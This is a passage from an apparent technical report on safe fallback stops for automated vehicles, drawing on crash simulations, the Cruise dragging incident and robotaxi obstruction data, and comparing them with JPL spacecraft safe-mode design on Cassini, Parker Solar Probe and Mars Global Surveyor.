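The last row shows why the expected condition must not depend on the system's design. If it did, a manufacturer could lower the standard for its cars by fitting a weaker backup. Under Smith's proposal the standard stays the same, and the weaker backup only makes failure more likely.

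Smith does not treat every failure as a reason for blame. A human driver blinded in a collision with a deer might also stop in the lane. But a vehicle, unlike a driver, can be redesigned with spare sensors, so it is useful to record that the system fell short even when the manufacturer acted reasonably. The proposal's minimum standard is that the vehicle should stop outside any lane in use unless the road or a mechanical fault prevents it. The same minimum applies at Levels 3 and 4, but who must meet it differs.

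There is a good case for keeping the definition flexible. In BSI's examples, an immediate halt might be right for a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner, while a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder. A fixed duty to reach the shoulder could make the car in the deer example cross a lane it cannot see. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of conditions, so that a vehicle can choose a less ambitious stop as it loses functions. Smith had earlier suggested ranking the options, from stopping in place up to reaching a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department.

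Smith's distinction is compatible with this flexibility because it does not require the damaged car to attempt the shoulder. The car still makes the best stop it can, and the expected condition is only a standard for judging the result. Deciding what was expected in a particular case is harder, because someone has to judge whether the shoulder was wide enough, whether traffic left a gap and whether a damaged part belonged to the driving system. US vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation already considers the UN's comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" too vague to meet that requirement.

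Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring manufacturers to report the location, duration and cause whenever a vehicle stops in an active traffic lane for longer than a set time. Manufacturers can record all three without deciding whether the place was safe, and investigators can then apply Smith's test to the cases that matter. The UN group taking over the question of stop locations is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

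## Is a stopped vehicle safe?

A stopped vehicle can still cause harm, although most rules for driverless vehicles treat a standstill as the end of the fallback. The driver behind may not brake in time, or the vehicle may block an ambulance. It also has to leave eventually, and someone may be in its way when it does.

### Braking with a car close behind

A remotely driven car has no driver once its radio link fails, and the simplest fallback is to brake at once and stop in the lane. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated how this affects the driver behind. They used drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road with a 50 km/h speed limit, and selected frames in which a car or van was clearly following another vehicle. They discarded cases where the following had lasted less than a second or a pedestrian or cyclist was close by. This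 left about 186,000 start scenes, each with the recorded speeds of the two vehicles and the gap between them.

In every scene, the front vehicle loses its link and immediately starts to brake. In one set of runs it brakes at 3.41 metres per second squared, which the researchers chose as a compromise between everyday and emergency braking. In the other set it brakes at half that rate.

The researchers used two models of the driver behind. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing for a fixed reaction time and then brakes at 3.41 metres per second squared until the car stops. The intelligent driver model, which traffic researchers use to simulate the flow of cars, continually adjusts the car's speed to keep a gap of at least 2 metres plus 1.6 seconds of travel. Braking tends to be more gradual in this model than in the sudden braking model. The table shows the percentage of start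 scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time | Firm braking, sudden model | Firm braking, intelligent model | Moderate braking, sudden model | Moderate braking, intelligent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 s | 8.1 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 s | 27.4 | 46.7 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 2.0 s | 49.0 | 73.1 | 19.1 | 35.0 |
| 2.5 s | 65.1 | 86.1 | 37.4 | 82.6 |

The results depend heavily on the reaction time. Brettin and colleagues cite earlier research that used 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, and an association of US highway officials uses 2.5 seconds. If 2 seconds covers nearly everyone, a typical driver reacts sooner, so the rows for 1 and 1.5 seconds may be a better guide to ordinary traffic. In those rows, firm braking still led to a collision in 8% to 47% of scenes.

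The highest figures for the intelligent driver model are probably too high. The simulation delays every adjustment by the full reaction time, including those the driver makes after starting to brake. A real driver who is already braking and sees the gap closing can press harder without waiting another 2.5 seconds.

If the front vehicle brakes more gently, the vehicle behind needs a smaller gap to avoid hitting it. Suppose both are travelling at the same speed *v*, and the driver behind has a reaction time *τ*. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by *vτ*, the distance the rear vehicle covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h and 2 seconds, that is about 28 metres. If the front vehicle brakes at a rate *a* and the rear one at twice that rate, the gap shrinks by only *aτ*², or about 7 metres. But the front vehicle now needs 57 metres to stop instead of 28, and nobody is steering it.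 It may leave its lane or hit something ahead, and the simulation doesn't cover either risk.

Brettin and colleagues emphasise that their percentages are shares of start scenes, not crash rates. Consecutive frames show the same two vehicles a fraction of a second apart, so one driver who follows too closely can account for many scenes. The simulation also does not model how often links fail, or how often another vehicle is close behind when one does. It covers a single road and assumes the rear car has no automatic emergency braking. The researchers present the result as evidence that such collisions are plausible, and argue that a developer cannot dismiss them as rare without data on how reliable the connection is.

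A stopped vehicle can endanger people even when it is empty. A lorry driver who hits it from behind may be injured, or the impact may push the vehicle into pedestrians on the pavement. If the lorry stops in time, the car behind may hit the lorry.

Existing driver aids do not solve the problem. Automatic emergency braking works only when a collision is imminent, and lane-keeping features require a human to supervise them. Under a proposed "free corridor", the operator would keep the path ahead clear, which would protect people in front of the vehicle but not those behind it.

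These results apply less directly to the shuttle. While its sensors and software work, it can monitor the traffic behind, slow down gradually and steer towards the kerb. But if it loses its main sensors or computer, it is in much the same position as a remotely driven car that has lost its link.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then injured her further by driving off to find a better place to stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports by outside investigators Cruise hired, one of them a partly redacted technical analysis. The times below are in seconds from when the taxi hit her.

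| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal. The taxi and a human-driven Nissan beside it are accelerating towards her from a green light. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has kept accelerating because its software predicts that she will be out of the way. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her path, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
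| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her along. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
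| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see that the taxi is already moving. |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by gradually slowing the car. |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 6 metres from where it first stopped. |

According to the technical report, the taxi would have avoided the first collision if it had braked when she entered its lane, but the software did not send a braking command until about half a second later.

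The taxi's second movement was a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it is usually sensible to clear the lane. The pedestrian was too close for the taxi's laser scanners to detect her properly. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise them as part of a person. An error in the taxi's map also contributed to the decision to move. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

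The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so no human could have intervened. The technical report acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. He adds that a vehicle should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it.

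In this case, a short wait would probably have been enough, because the assistants connected within five seconds and later described seeing a pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. But the vehicle must also send them the right information. The first recording they received was a three-second clip of the impact, and a longer one that arrived after three minutes still did not show the dragging.

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. If so, an attempt to reduce obstruction made a collision worse. The crash also supports the draft UN rule that a vehicle must stay put after a collision. Carmakers object to the long waits this could cause on remote roads. Letting a remote assistant release the vehicle could shorten those waits, provided the link works and someone answers.

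In this case, the stop that Bryant Walker Smith calls the expected condition would have been in the traffic lane, because the taxi could not safely go anywhere else with a person under it. The taxi had already stopped in the lane, but its software did not detect that someone was underneath.

Cruise did not initially tell the public about the dragging, and California regulators said the company had not told them either. On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles.

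### Blocked lanes and emergency vehicles

Most complaints about stopped robotaxis involve no collision. San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by the time Koopman and Widen examined the problem in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and the fire department later raised the total to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these cases injured a person, but they delayed crews and distracted people dealing with emergencies.

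*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 public reports of such incidents from 2022 to 2026. In one of the most serious, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. The survey does not establish how long this took or whether the delay harmed any patient.

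Another report from Austin describes an ordinary ODD exit. During severe weather in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as their designers intended, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding that followed a loss of communications, apparently because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile network. A single failure can stop many cars that share a network at once, and the stopped cars may block one another as well as everyone else.

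Collections like this one can show that a type of incident happens and suggest how, but they cannot establish how often it happens, because the survey does not report how far the vehicles drove or how many times they stopped without causing trouble. News outlets are also more likely to cover a blocked ambulance than a car that waited harmlessly at a kerb. Five of the 11 entries come from coverage of a single hearing, and one concerns a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine.

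Some entries in the survey involve vehicles that moved rather than stopped. One car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. In another entry, evidently the Cruise crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless car then dragged her underneath it, causing additional harm by moving when it should have stayed where it was.

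Tandon and colleagues assign each incident to a failure of perception, planning or control. They worked largely from news stories and hearings, without the vehicles' own records, so the labels are best read as educated guesses. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect it, or detected it but had no plan for getting out of the way. Their main recommendation, which does not depend on these labels, is that vehicles should understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers, firefighters and road workers, so that a person standing next to a stopped car can get it to move.

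### Ranking the places to stop

A vehicle that can still drive can usually choose where to stop. In the article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith ranks stopping places in many steps, separating even narrow shoulders from wide ones and ending at the entrance of a hospital emergency department.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reduces the choice to two categories. A vehicle should "park" outside the traffic lanes if it still has enough steering, braking, power and perception to do so. Otherwise it should make a controlled stop in its path. The consortium lists situations in which stopping in the path is the best or only option:

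- heavy traffic keeps the vehicle from reaching the roadside before its reserve power runs out
- an axle breaks, or a steering or brake actuator does not respond
- several sensors contradict one another, or something like a swarm of insects blinds many of them at once
- a cyberattack occurs for which the vehicle has no defence
- snow suddenly reduces visibility to almost nothing
- a flood, a sinkhole or a fallen tree blocks both the road and the shoulder

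The consortium therefore wants every vehicle to keep enough sensing, control and power in reserve at all times for a controlled stop, even while it is heading for a better place to stop. A car that can travel at 120 km/h needs enough stored energy to brake from that speed. Once stationary, it should not need power to stay in place.

The hardest part is deciding when to give up on reaching a safer place to stop. A car with failing power might reach the shoulder in 20 seconds, or it might lose its steering halfway across a lane. The consortium acknowledged that no acceptance criteria existed for this decision and asked standards bodies to write them.

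A fixed ranking of stopping places can also lead to the wrong choice. The entrance to an emergency department is a good destination for a car with an unconscious passenger, but an empty car with a broken sensor would only block ambulances there. For the Cruise taxi, pulling over to the side of the road was far worse than staying in the lane.

### Leaving the fallback state

Someone eventually has to decide what happens to a stopped vehicle. Kröger and Brettin examine this decision for privately owned cars, assuming that a remote operator makes it. The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" with reduced capabilities to a better place. The right choice depends on where the car stopped and why.

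There is a strong case for moving a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, because other vehicles approach at high speed. If a fault caused the stop, the operator should check whether the car can still drive to the shoulder. Moving it is also risky, because the link could fail halfway, the damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, or it could surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. If the car stopped because of an ODD exit or something its designers had not considered, the operator should check immediately whether it can continue.

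A motorway shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but returning from it means joining fast traffic from a standstill. If a car stops there because of heavy rain, it is back inside its domain once the rain ends, but the operator may still decide that waiting on the shoulder is less dangerous than rejoining traffic. In a city, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. An operator should still try to get the car out of the lane, but once it is at the roadside there is normally time to send someone to collect it.

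Kröger and Brettin compare these options using illustrative, not measured, levels of risk. To examine the decisions in more detail, they held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants and drew "scenario trees" for five causes of a stop, such as a failure of the car's power supply. Each tree starts from the cause and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome.

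Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. In other cases the car would have kept driving when it should not have, which led the researchers to ask whether someone needs to monitor it continuously from outside. The trees do not show how likely these outcomes are, because the participants did not assign probabilities to the branches.

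The operator also has to rely mainly on information from the stopped vehicle, whose sensors may be the reason it stopped. If a camera failed, the operator may be unable to see the gap the car needs to drive into. The operator may also be looking after several other vehicles, and may have had little to do for hours before the alarm.

Rules give the operator little guidance. The EU regulation leaves the procedure for taking over to the manufacturer's operating manual. Under Swiss and German rules, the operator checks manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. Kröger and Brettin found no details on removing a vehicle whose fault persists, or on partial failures, such as when a car still drives normally but has lost its backup power supply.

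The gap exists partly because lawmakers and engineers often treat the fallback as complete once the vehicle stops, and partly because a general rule would be hard to write. The least dangerous action depends on the fault, the road and the traffic. A rule could at least require manufacturers to plan for each combination of stopping place and reason for stopping, and to show that an operator would have enough information to choose what to do.

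Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptably risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by changing the ODD. If a fallback on a certain stretch of road would leave the car in an unacceptable position, the car should not drive itself there, even if it can handle the road when everything works. A manufacturer could, for example, exclude a long bridge with no shoulder. The ODD would then depend on where a vehicle can safely stop as well as where it can safely drive, which could rule out some of the roads customers most want to use.

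### When is a stop acceptable?

Stopping in a traffic lane may be tolerable if it is rare and brief. Kröger and Brettin write in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* that a minimal-risk condition is acceptable only if the assessment accounts for how often such manoeuvres happen, how risky the stopping position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

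These three factors can be combined in a rough formula. Let *F* be the number of stops a fleet makes per day, *r* the expected number of crashes per minute of standing still, and *D* the average length of a stop in minutes. The manoeuvre itself also carries a risk *m*, as the braking simulation shows. The expected number of crashes per day is then

*F* × (*m* + *rD*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet makes 100 stops a day in traffic lanes and each lasts ten minutes. One stopping manoeuvre in 5,000 causes a crash, and standing in a lane causes one crash per 20,000 minutes. The manoeuvres then cause 0.02 crashes a day and the standing causes 0.05, for a total of 0.07 a day, or about one crash every two weeks.

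If faster assistance cuts the average stop to two minutes, the total falls to 0.03. Even instant assistance could not bring it below 0.02, because the cars would still have braked 100 times. To go lower, the company has to make its cars stop less often or more gently. Faster assistance therefore helps most when stops are long, while fewer false alarms reduce the risk from both braking and standing still.

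The formula counts only crashes, so a company that used it alone would ignore a blocked ambulance. It also treats the danger per minute as constant, but the risk can change during the wait, for instance when night falls or a fire engine needs the street. In the San Francisco blackout, a short stop at one junction could become a long one because other stopped cars were in the way. A limit on the longest stops would therefore be a useful addition to any limit on their average length.

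### The case for stopping

None of this makes it safe to carry on without working sensors or a driver. Brettin and colleagues consider the risk of continuing after a lost link unreasonably high, and they criticise only the choice of sudden braking as the fallback. A halt also limits the damage that can be done by a system that has misclassified its situation. The Cruise taxi caused its additional harm when it started moving again after stopping.

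Large fleets of driverless cars now provide evidence about overall safety. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to CBT News, the study covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles driven by humans.

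Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that injury crashes were 81% less frequent and single-vehicle crashes 85% less frequent. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the whole study includes only about 64 Waymo crashes, so the figures for individual cities are much less certain than the total.

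The injury figure may make Waymo's cars look somewhat safer than they are, because they often drive empty and expose fewer people in a collision, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. The cars did not use freeways during the study period, so the study provides no evidence about stops on freeways, where a stationary car is in the most danger.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more driving. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that in more than 220 million miles, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. By September the total had passed 270 million miles, and Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes.

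The June comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it should include those in which another driver hit a stopped Waymo car. If fallback stops were causing many injuries, a total reduction of 82% would be hard to achieve. This is good evidence that robotaxis that stop when in doubt can be much safer overall than human drivers.

It is weaker evidence for any particular halt rule. Waymo's cars have no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, and this advantage could outweigh many crashes from badly chosen stops. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that in the IIHS study Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The braking simulation concerns the opposite case, in which another driver hits the vehicle that stopped. To test the simulation against real traffic, researchers would need to know how often such crashes happen during or after a fallback,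 and how long the cars spend stopped in traffic lanes. The published comparisons do not separate these crashes from the rest.

### Why crash counts leave out obstruction

Crash counts miss some of the harm a stopped vehicle can cause. They don't include a robotaxi that blocks a fire station for 40 minutes without being hit, or one that makes an ambulance take a longer route, even if the patient's condition worsens on the way. If drivers swerve around a stopped car and hit each other, the crash may be recorded without any mention of the car that caused it.

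Koopman and Widen trace this omission partly to the way engineers define safety. ISO 26262, a car industry standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but covers only the risk of injuries caused by a malfunction. A robotaxi that stops as its designers intended has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, but still assumes that most harm comes from crashes. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

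Koopman and Widen want definitions of safety to require a vehicle to stay within its ODD and to respond in an acceptably safe way when events force it out "on short notice". A stop that prevents a collision but traps a fire engine might not meet the second requirement.

Nobody can tell whether robotaxis obstruct emergency services more often per mile than other traffic does without records of stops in traffic lanes, including whether an emergency vehicle was waiting. Those records would have to cover human drivers too, since they also break down and double-park. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting automated vehicles' crashes and mileage. That system would make comparisons like IIHS's own easier, but better crash data would not measure obstruction.

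Even with such records, a single total could hide who is harmed. A passenger benefits from a car that crashes less often, but its cautious stops may harm a person waiting for an ambulance. Eleven of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services.

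## What do spacecraft do when they cannot wait for Earth?

A spacecraft between planets has no traffic around it, so its fallback state, safe mode, avoids the dangers of a car stopped in a lane. But safe mode has to maintain power, temperature and a radio link until people on Earth find the problem, and all three can depend on which way the spacecraft points.

### Entering safe mode

Programs called fault monitors compare measurements such as voltage, temperature and orientation with preset limits. Many respond only after several bad readings in a row, so that a momentary glitch does not trigger them, as Morgan explains in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (2011). JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of the agency's planetary missions. When a monitor confirms a serious fault, a typical JPL spacecraft makes these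 changes:

- it stops the sequence of commands it was carrying out
- it switches off everything it does not need to survive, including its science instruments
- it turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature within limits
- it changes to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but does not need precise pointing
- it opens a radio link in both directions and waits for commands

These aims can conflict. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of recommended practice, puts hardware safety first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to send data third. Engineers may be able to repair a spacecraft that cannot send data, but only if it can still receive commands.

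Safe mode is a program, so it cannot run if the computer loses power. Most spacecraft therefore have a separate response to low voltage. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004, the power system would disconnect all three generators, switch off non-essential equipment and restart the essential parts. The computer would then reconnect the working generators and enter safe mode.

Cassini's safe mode pointed the spacecraft's large dish at the Sun. From Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees from the Sun, so the dish also pointed roughly at Earth. The link carried only 5 bits a second to Earth and about 8 bits a second in the other direction. Sending a message of 1,000 characters to Earth would have taken almost 27 minutes.

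The team could tolerate that during the seven-year journey, when it allowed two weeks for a recovery. At Saturn, Cassini needed three course corrections on each orbit, and a long recovery could have taken it off its planned route. According to Morgan, engineers added a program that switched to the large dish's faster link one hour after safe mode began. This raised the rate to Earth to 1,896 bits a second and cut the time for the same message to about four seconds.

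### When no command arrives

A spacecraft whose receiver has failed could wait in safe mode forever. To prevent this, Cassini's computer ran a command-loss timer, which counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the software treated the silence as an onboard fault and began to reconfigure the spacecraft's equipment.

| Stage | What Cassini would do |
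|---|---|
| Timer reaches zero | Select a backup oscillator for the radio and enter safe mode |
| Next 15 hours | Wait for a command |
| Following days | Replace radio units with their backups, one group at a time, and wait 5 to 7 hours after each change |
| After about 5 days and 20 hours | Switch to the backup computer, which repeats the process |

Each pause lasted at least two round trips of the radio signal, which gave operators time to try the new combination. The process ended when a command got through, and Cassini then kept using the equipment that had received it. Most fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm cannot keep triggering them. Morgan notes in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that the command-loss response is the exception and continues until it succeeds.

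The timer cannot distinguish a broken receiver from a broken antenna on Earth, or from operators who have sent nothing for a week. In the last two cases, the spacecraft would switch from working parts to backups. This does little harm if the backups also work, but a spacecraft that never reacted to a dead receiver would be lost.

### What the spacecraft handles and what it leaves to Earth

Under JPL's practice, a spacecraft responds to a fault itself only if operators on the ground cannot feasibly or practically do so, or if the response is needed within two weeks of detection. Operators handle all other faults. Even when the spacecraft responds by itself, operators diagnose the cause and decide when to resume normal operations.

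Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close while Cassini is pressurising its fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first bad reading arrived on Earth more than an hour later, so the spacecraft has to respond on its own. People on Earth have time to discuss a slower fault, such as a camera gradually losing sensitivity.

After a fault, JPL wants a spacecraft in safe mode to remain safe and able to receive commands for at least the same two weeks. *Initialization*, part of NASA's software engineering handbook, contains a JPL rule that the resulting state be "safe, sustainable, ground commandable". According to the rule, 14 days is a typical duration, based on the interval between contacts, and one missed contact should not create an emergency. The spacecraft need not transmit continuously, but operators must be able to predict when it will.

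The designers therefore chose a holding time with the response time in mind, which the rules for driverless cars rarely require. This is much easier for spacecraft because engineers can calculate how sunlight and temperature will change over two weeks, whereas nobody can predict when an ambulance will need a particular street.

False alarms are also less of a problem. JPL requires that a spacecraft be able to enter a fault response by mistake without endangering itself or the mission, though this is only a goal during critical events. Designers who meet this requirement can set the monitors to react to fairly weak signs of trouble, because an unnecessary halt loses only some science and a few days' work.

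Cassini entered safe mode six times between its launch in October 1997 and November 2010. Cosmic rays caused two of these events, and operator errors caused two more. The other two were caused by a backup star sensor that was misaligned with the main one and a software setting that was too sensitive. JPL does not require on-board protection against operators' mistakes, but Cassini's monitors caught both because they detected the effects of a mistake without having to identify it. This is an advantage over a list of permitted conditions, but safe mode works only if an unforeseen problem disturbs something the spacecraft measures.

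### How often it happens and how long it lasts

The best statistics come from a dataset that Imken and colleagues compiled of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted a Weibull distribution to the time between events and another to the recovery time. Engineers often use this distribution to describe how long things last before they fail. The chance that more than a time *t* passes before the next event is

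exp[−(*t*/*θ*)^*β*]

The scale *θ* is the time by which about 63% of the waits have ended. The shape *β* describes how the chance of an event changes during the wait. The chance stays the same if *β* is 1, falls if *β* is below 1, and rises if *β* is above 1.

| | Shape *β* | Scale *θ* | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between events | 0.867 | 228 days | 245 days | 149 days |
| Recovery time | 1.144 | 59 hours | 56 hours | 43 hours |

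A typical spacecraft thus enters safe mode once or twice a year and needs about two days to recover. Because *β* is below 1 for the time between events, a spacecraft is more likely to enter safe mode soon after a previous event than after a long period without one. Under the model, the chance of another event in the next 30 days is 16% just after an event and 10% after a year without one.

The risk could appear to fall even if individual spacecraft do not become more reliable as they age, because the model treats all 240 events as coming from one population, although some missions have more trouble than others. If each spacecraft had its own constant rate of events, the long quiet periods would come mostly from the reliable ones, and the combined data would still show a falling risk. The averages also vary between missions. One Mars mission in the dataset went an average of 186 days between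 events and took 76 hours to recover.

For recovery time, *β* is slightly above 1, so the longer engineers have been working on a problem, the more likely they are to solve it in the next hour. Under this model, about 4% of recoveries take more than a week and fewer than one in 1,000 take more than two. Pujari and colleagues found that a mixture of two Weibull distributions fits the recoveries better. In that mixture, about 5% of recoveries cluster around nine days and the others are usually much shorter.

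Recovery is only part of an outage, because operators first have to discover that the spacecraft is in safe mode. In a simulation of a proposed Mars orbiter, Pujari and colleagues assumed that contacts occur every three days and that resuming normal operations takes 12 hours. With a full three-day wait and those 12 hours added to the recovery time, the single Weibull model predicts that about one outage in 200 will last more than two weeks. A holding time of two weeks therefore seems well chosen. But the model assumes that every recovery eventually succeeds, so it cannot represent a spacecraft that is lost in safe mode.

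The simulation also estimated how much time the proposed orbiter would lose to halts. Only 0.3% of simulated missions lost more than 82 to 85 days out of six years. The orbiter would use electric engines, whose weak thrust has to continue for weeks or months at a time. If it lost that many days during a long period of thrust, it could reach Mars late or need extra fuel.

### Events that the spacecraft must finish

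Some tasks allow only one attempt. In July 2004, Cassini fired its engine to slow down enough for Saturn's gravity to capture it. If it had stopped the burn, turned to a safe orientation and waited for instructions, it would have survived but flown past the planet. NASA calls such tasks critical events. Landing is another example, because a lander such as Hakuto-R cannot stop its descent.

During a critical event, the priorities are reversed, and JPL wants the fault response to ensure the event is completed on time, "with spacecraft safety having lower priority". In this report's terms, the spacecraft must be fail-operational until the event is over and can be fail-safe afterwards.

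Morgan distinguishes faults that interfere with the spacecraft's current sequence of stored commands from those that do not. If a fault does not interfere, the repair and the sequence can run at the same time. If it does, the spacecraft cancels an ordinary sequence and leaves it for operators to restart, but it only pauses a critical sequence and resumes it as soon as the repair is complete.

Operators can also disable some monitors before the event so that an erroneous reading cannot interrupt it. This removes some protection against real faults, so they have to decide months in advance whether a false alarm or a missed fault would be worse. According to NASA, if a computer crashes during the event, a spacecraft with only one may have to restart it then, while a spacecraft with several may ignore the failed machine and rely on the rest.

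Cassini's delivery of the Huygens probe shows how much preparation a single attempt can need. Huygens was to descend through the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan in January 2005. It could store very little data, so it had to transmit its measurements to Cassini as it fell. In February 2000, engineers tested the link by sending Cassini a simulated probe signal from Earth. They found that Cassini's receiver could not properly decode the signal with the frequency shift expected at the planned relative speed of 5.6 kilometres a second.

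Nobody could replace the receiver, but almost five years remained before the descent. Morgan describes how European and American engineers redesigned Cassini's first orbits to pass Titan at a greater distance, which reduced the Doppler shift. They also heated the probe's transmitters before the descent to adjust their frequency. A program in a spare slot of Cassini's fault-protection software repeated a command every 12 seconds to hold the receiver in a suitable test mode. Huygens landed successfully, although Cassini received only one of the probe's two data channels.

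The receiver was outside the conditions it was designed for, even though no part had broken. Halting during the descent would have lost the data. The team saved the mission because a test that reproduced the real signal revealed the limit early.

### Parker Solar Probe

Parker Solar Probe's dangerous period lasts for days and recurs on every orbit. NASA launched the spacecraft in August 2018 to fly repeatedly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, eventually within about 6 million kilometres of the surface. Closer than 0.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, its heat shield must face the Sun and shade the rest of the spacecraft, except for a few parts built for the heat, such as the solar panels.

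The spacecraft cannot contact Earth during many of these passes, so it has to detect and correct pointing errors and computer faults by itself, as Jones, Fretz and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019). It still has to do this in safe mode. Its thrusters, computers, sensors and cooling system have to keep working after a fault because the shadow protects the spacecraft only while it keeps turning to face the Sun.

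The spacecraft is designed to avoid safe mode where possible. If the software can trace a fault to one subsystem, it deals with the fault there and the spacecraft continues to take measurements. Nine conditions are serious enough to trigger one of three safe modes. Seven of these, which involve power, temperature or orientation and include a warning that sunlight may reach unprotected parts, trigger a mode that secures the solar panels. A computer that restarts too often triggers a standby mode. An expired command-loss timer triggers a mode in which the spacecraft searches for Earth.

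To find dangerous faults in Parker Solar Probe, engineers used a standard method that lists each way a part can fail and traces the effects. For each failure, they also asked whether and how it could let sunlight reach the unprotected parts. The method usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss a combination of two. The team therefore also worked backwards from each dangerous effect to look for causes missing from the list.

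Jones and colleagues reported that, by 2019, Parker Solar Probe had repeatedly survived its passes by the Sun. This is strong evidence that a machine can protect itself for days without human help when its designers know the main danger precisely. The spacecraft's overriding rule is to keep its shield towards the Sun, which is easy to find.

### How safe mode killed Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for almost a decade when NASA lost contact with it in November 2006. Its safe mode, which the mission called contingency mode, drained its batteries. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to a minor correction.

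The spacecraft had two control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the antenna direction for contingency mode in both, but entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was harmless, but when they tried to remove it in June 2006, they wrote the new value to the wrong place in memory. The mistake disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction the spacecraft would use in an emergency.

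Nothing happened for five months, until a routine command on 2 November drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault protection wrongly registered the panel's drive as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode. The spacecraft then turned to an orientation that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other could not power the whole spacecraft, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

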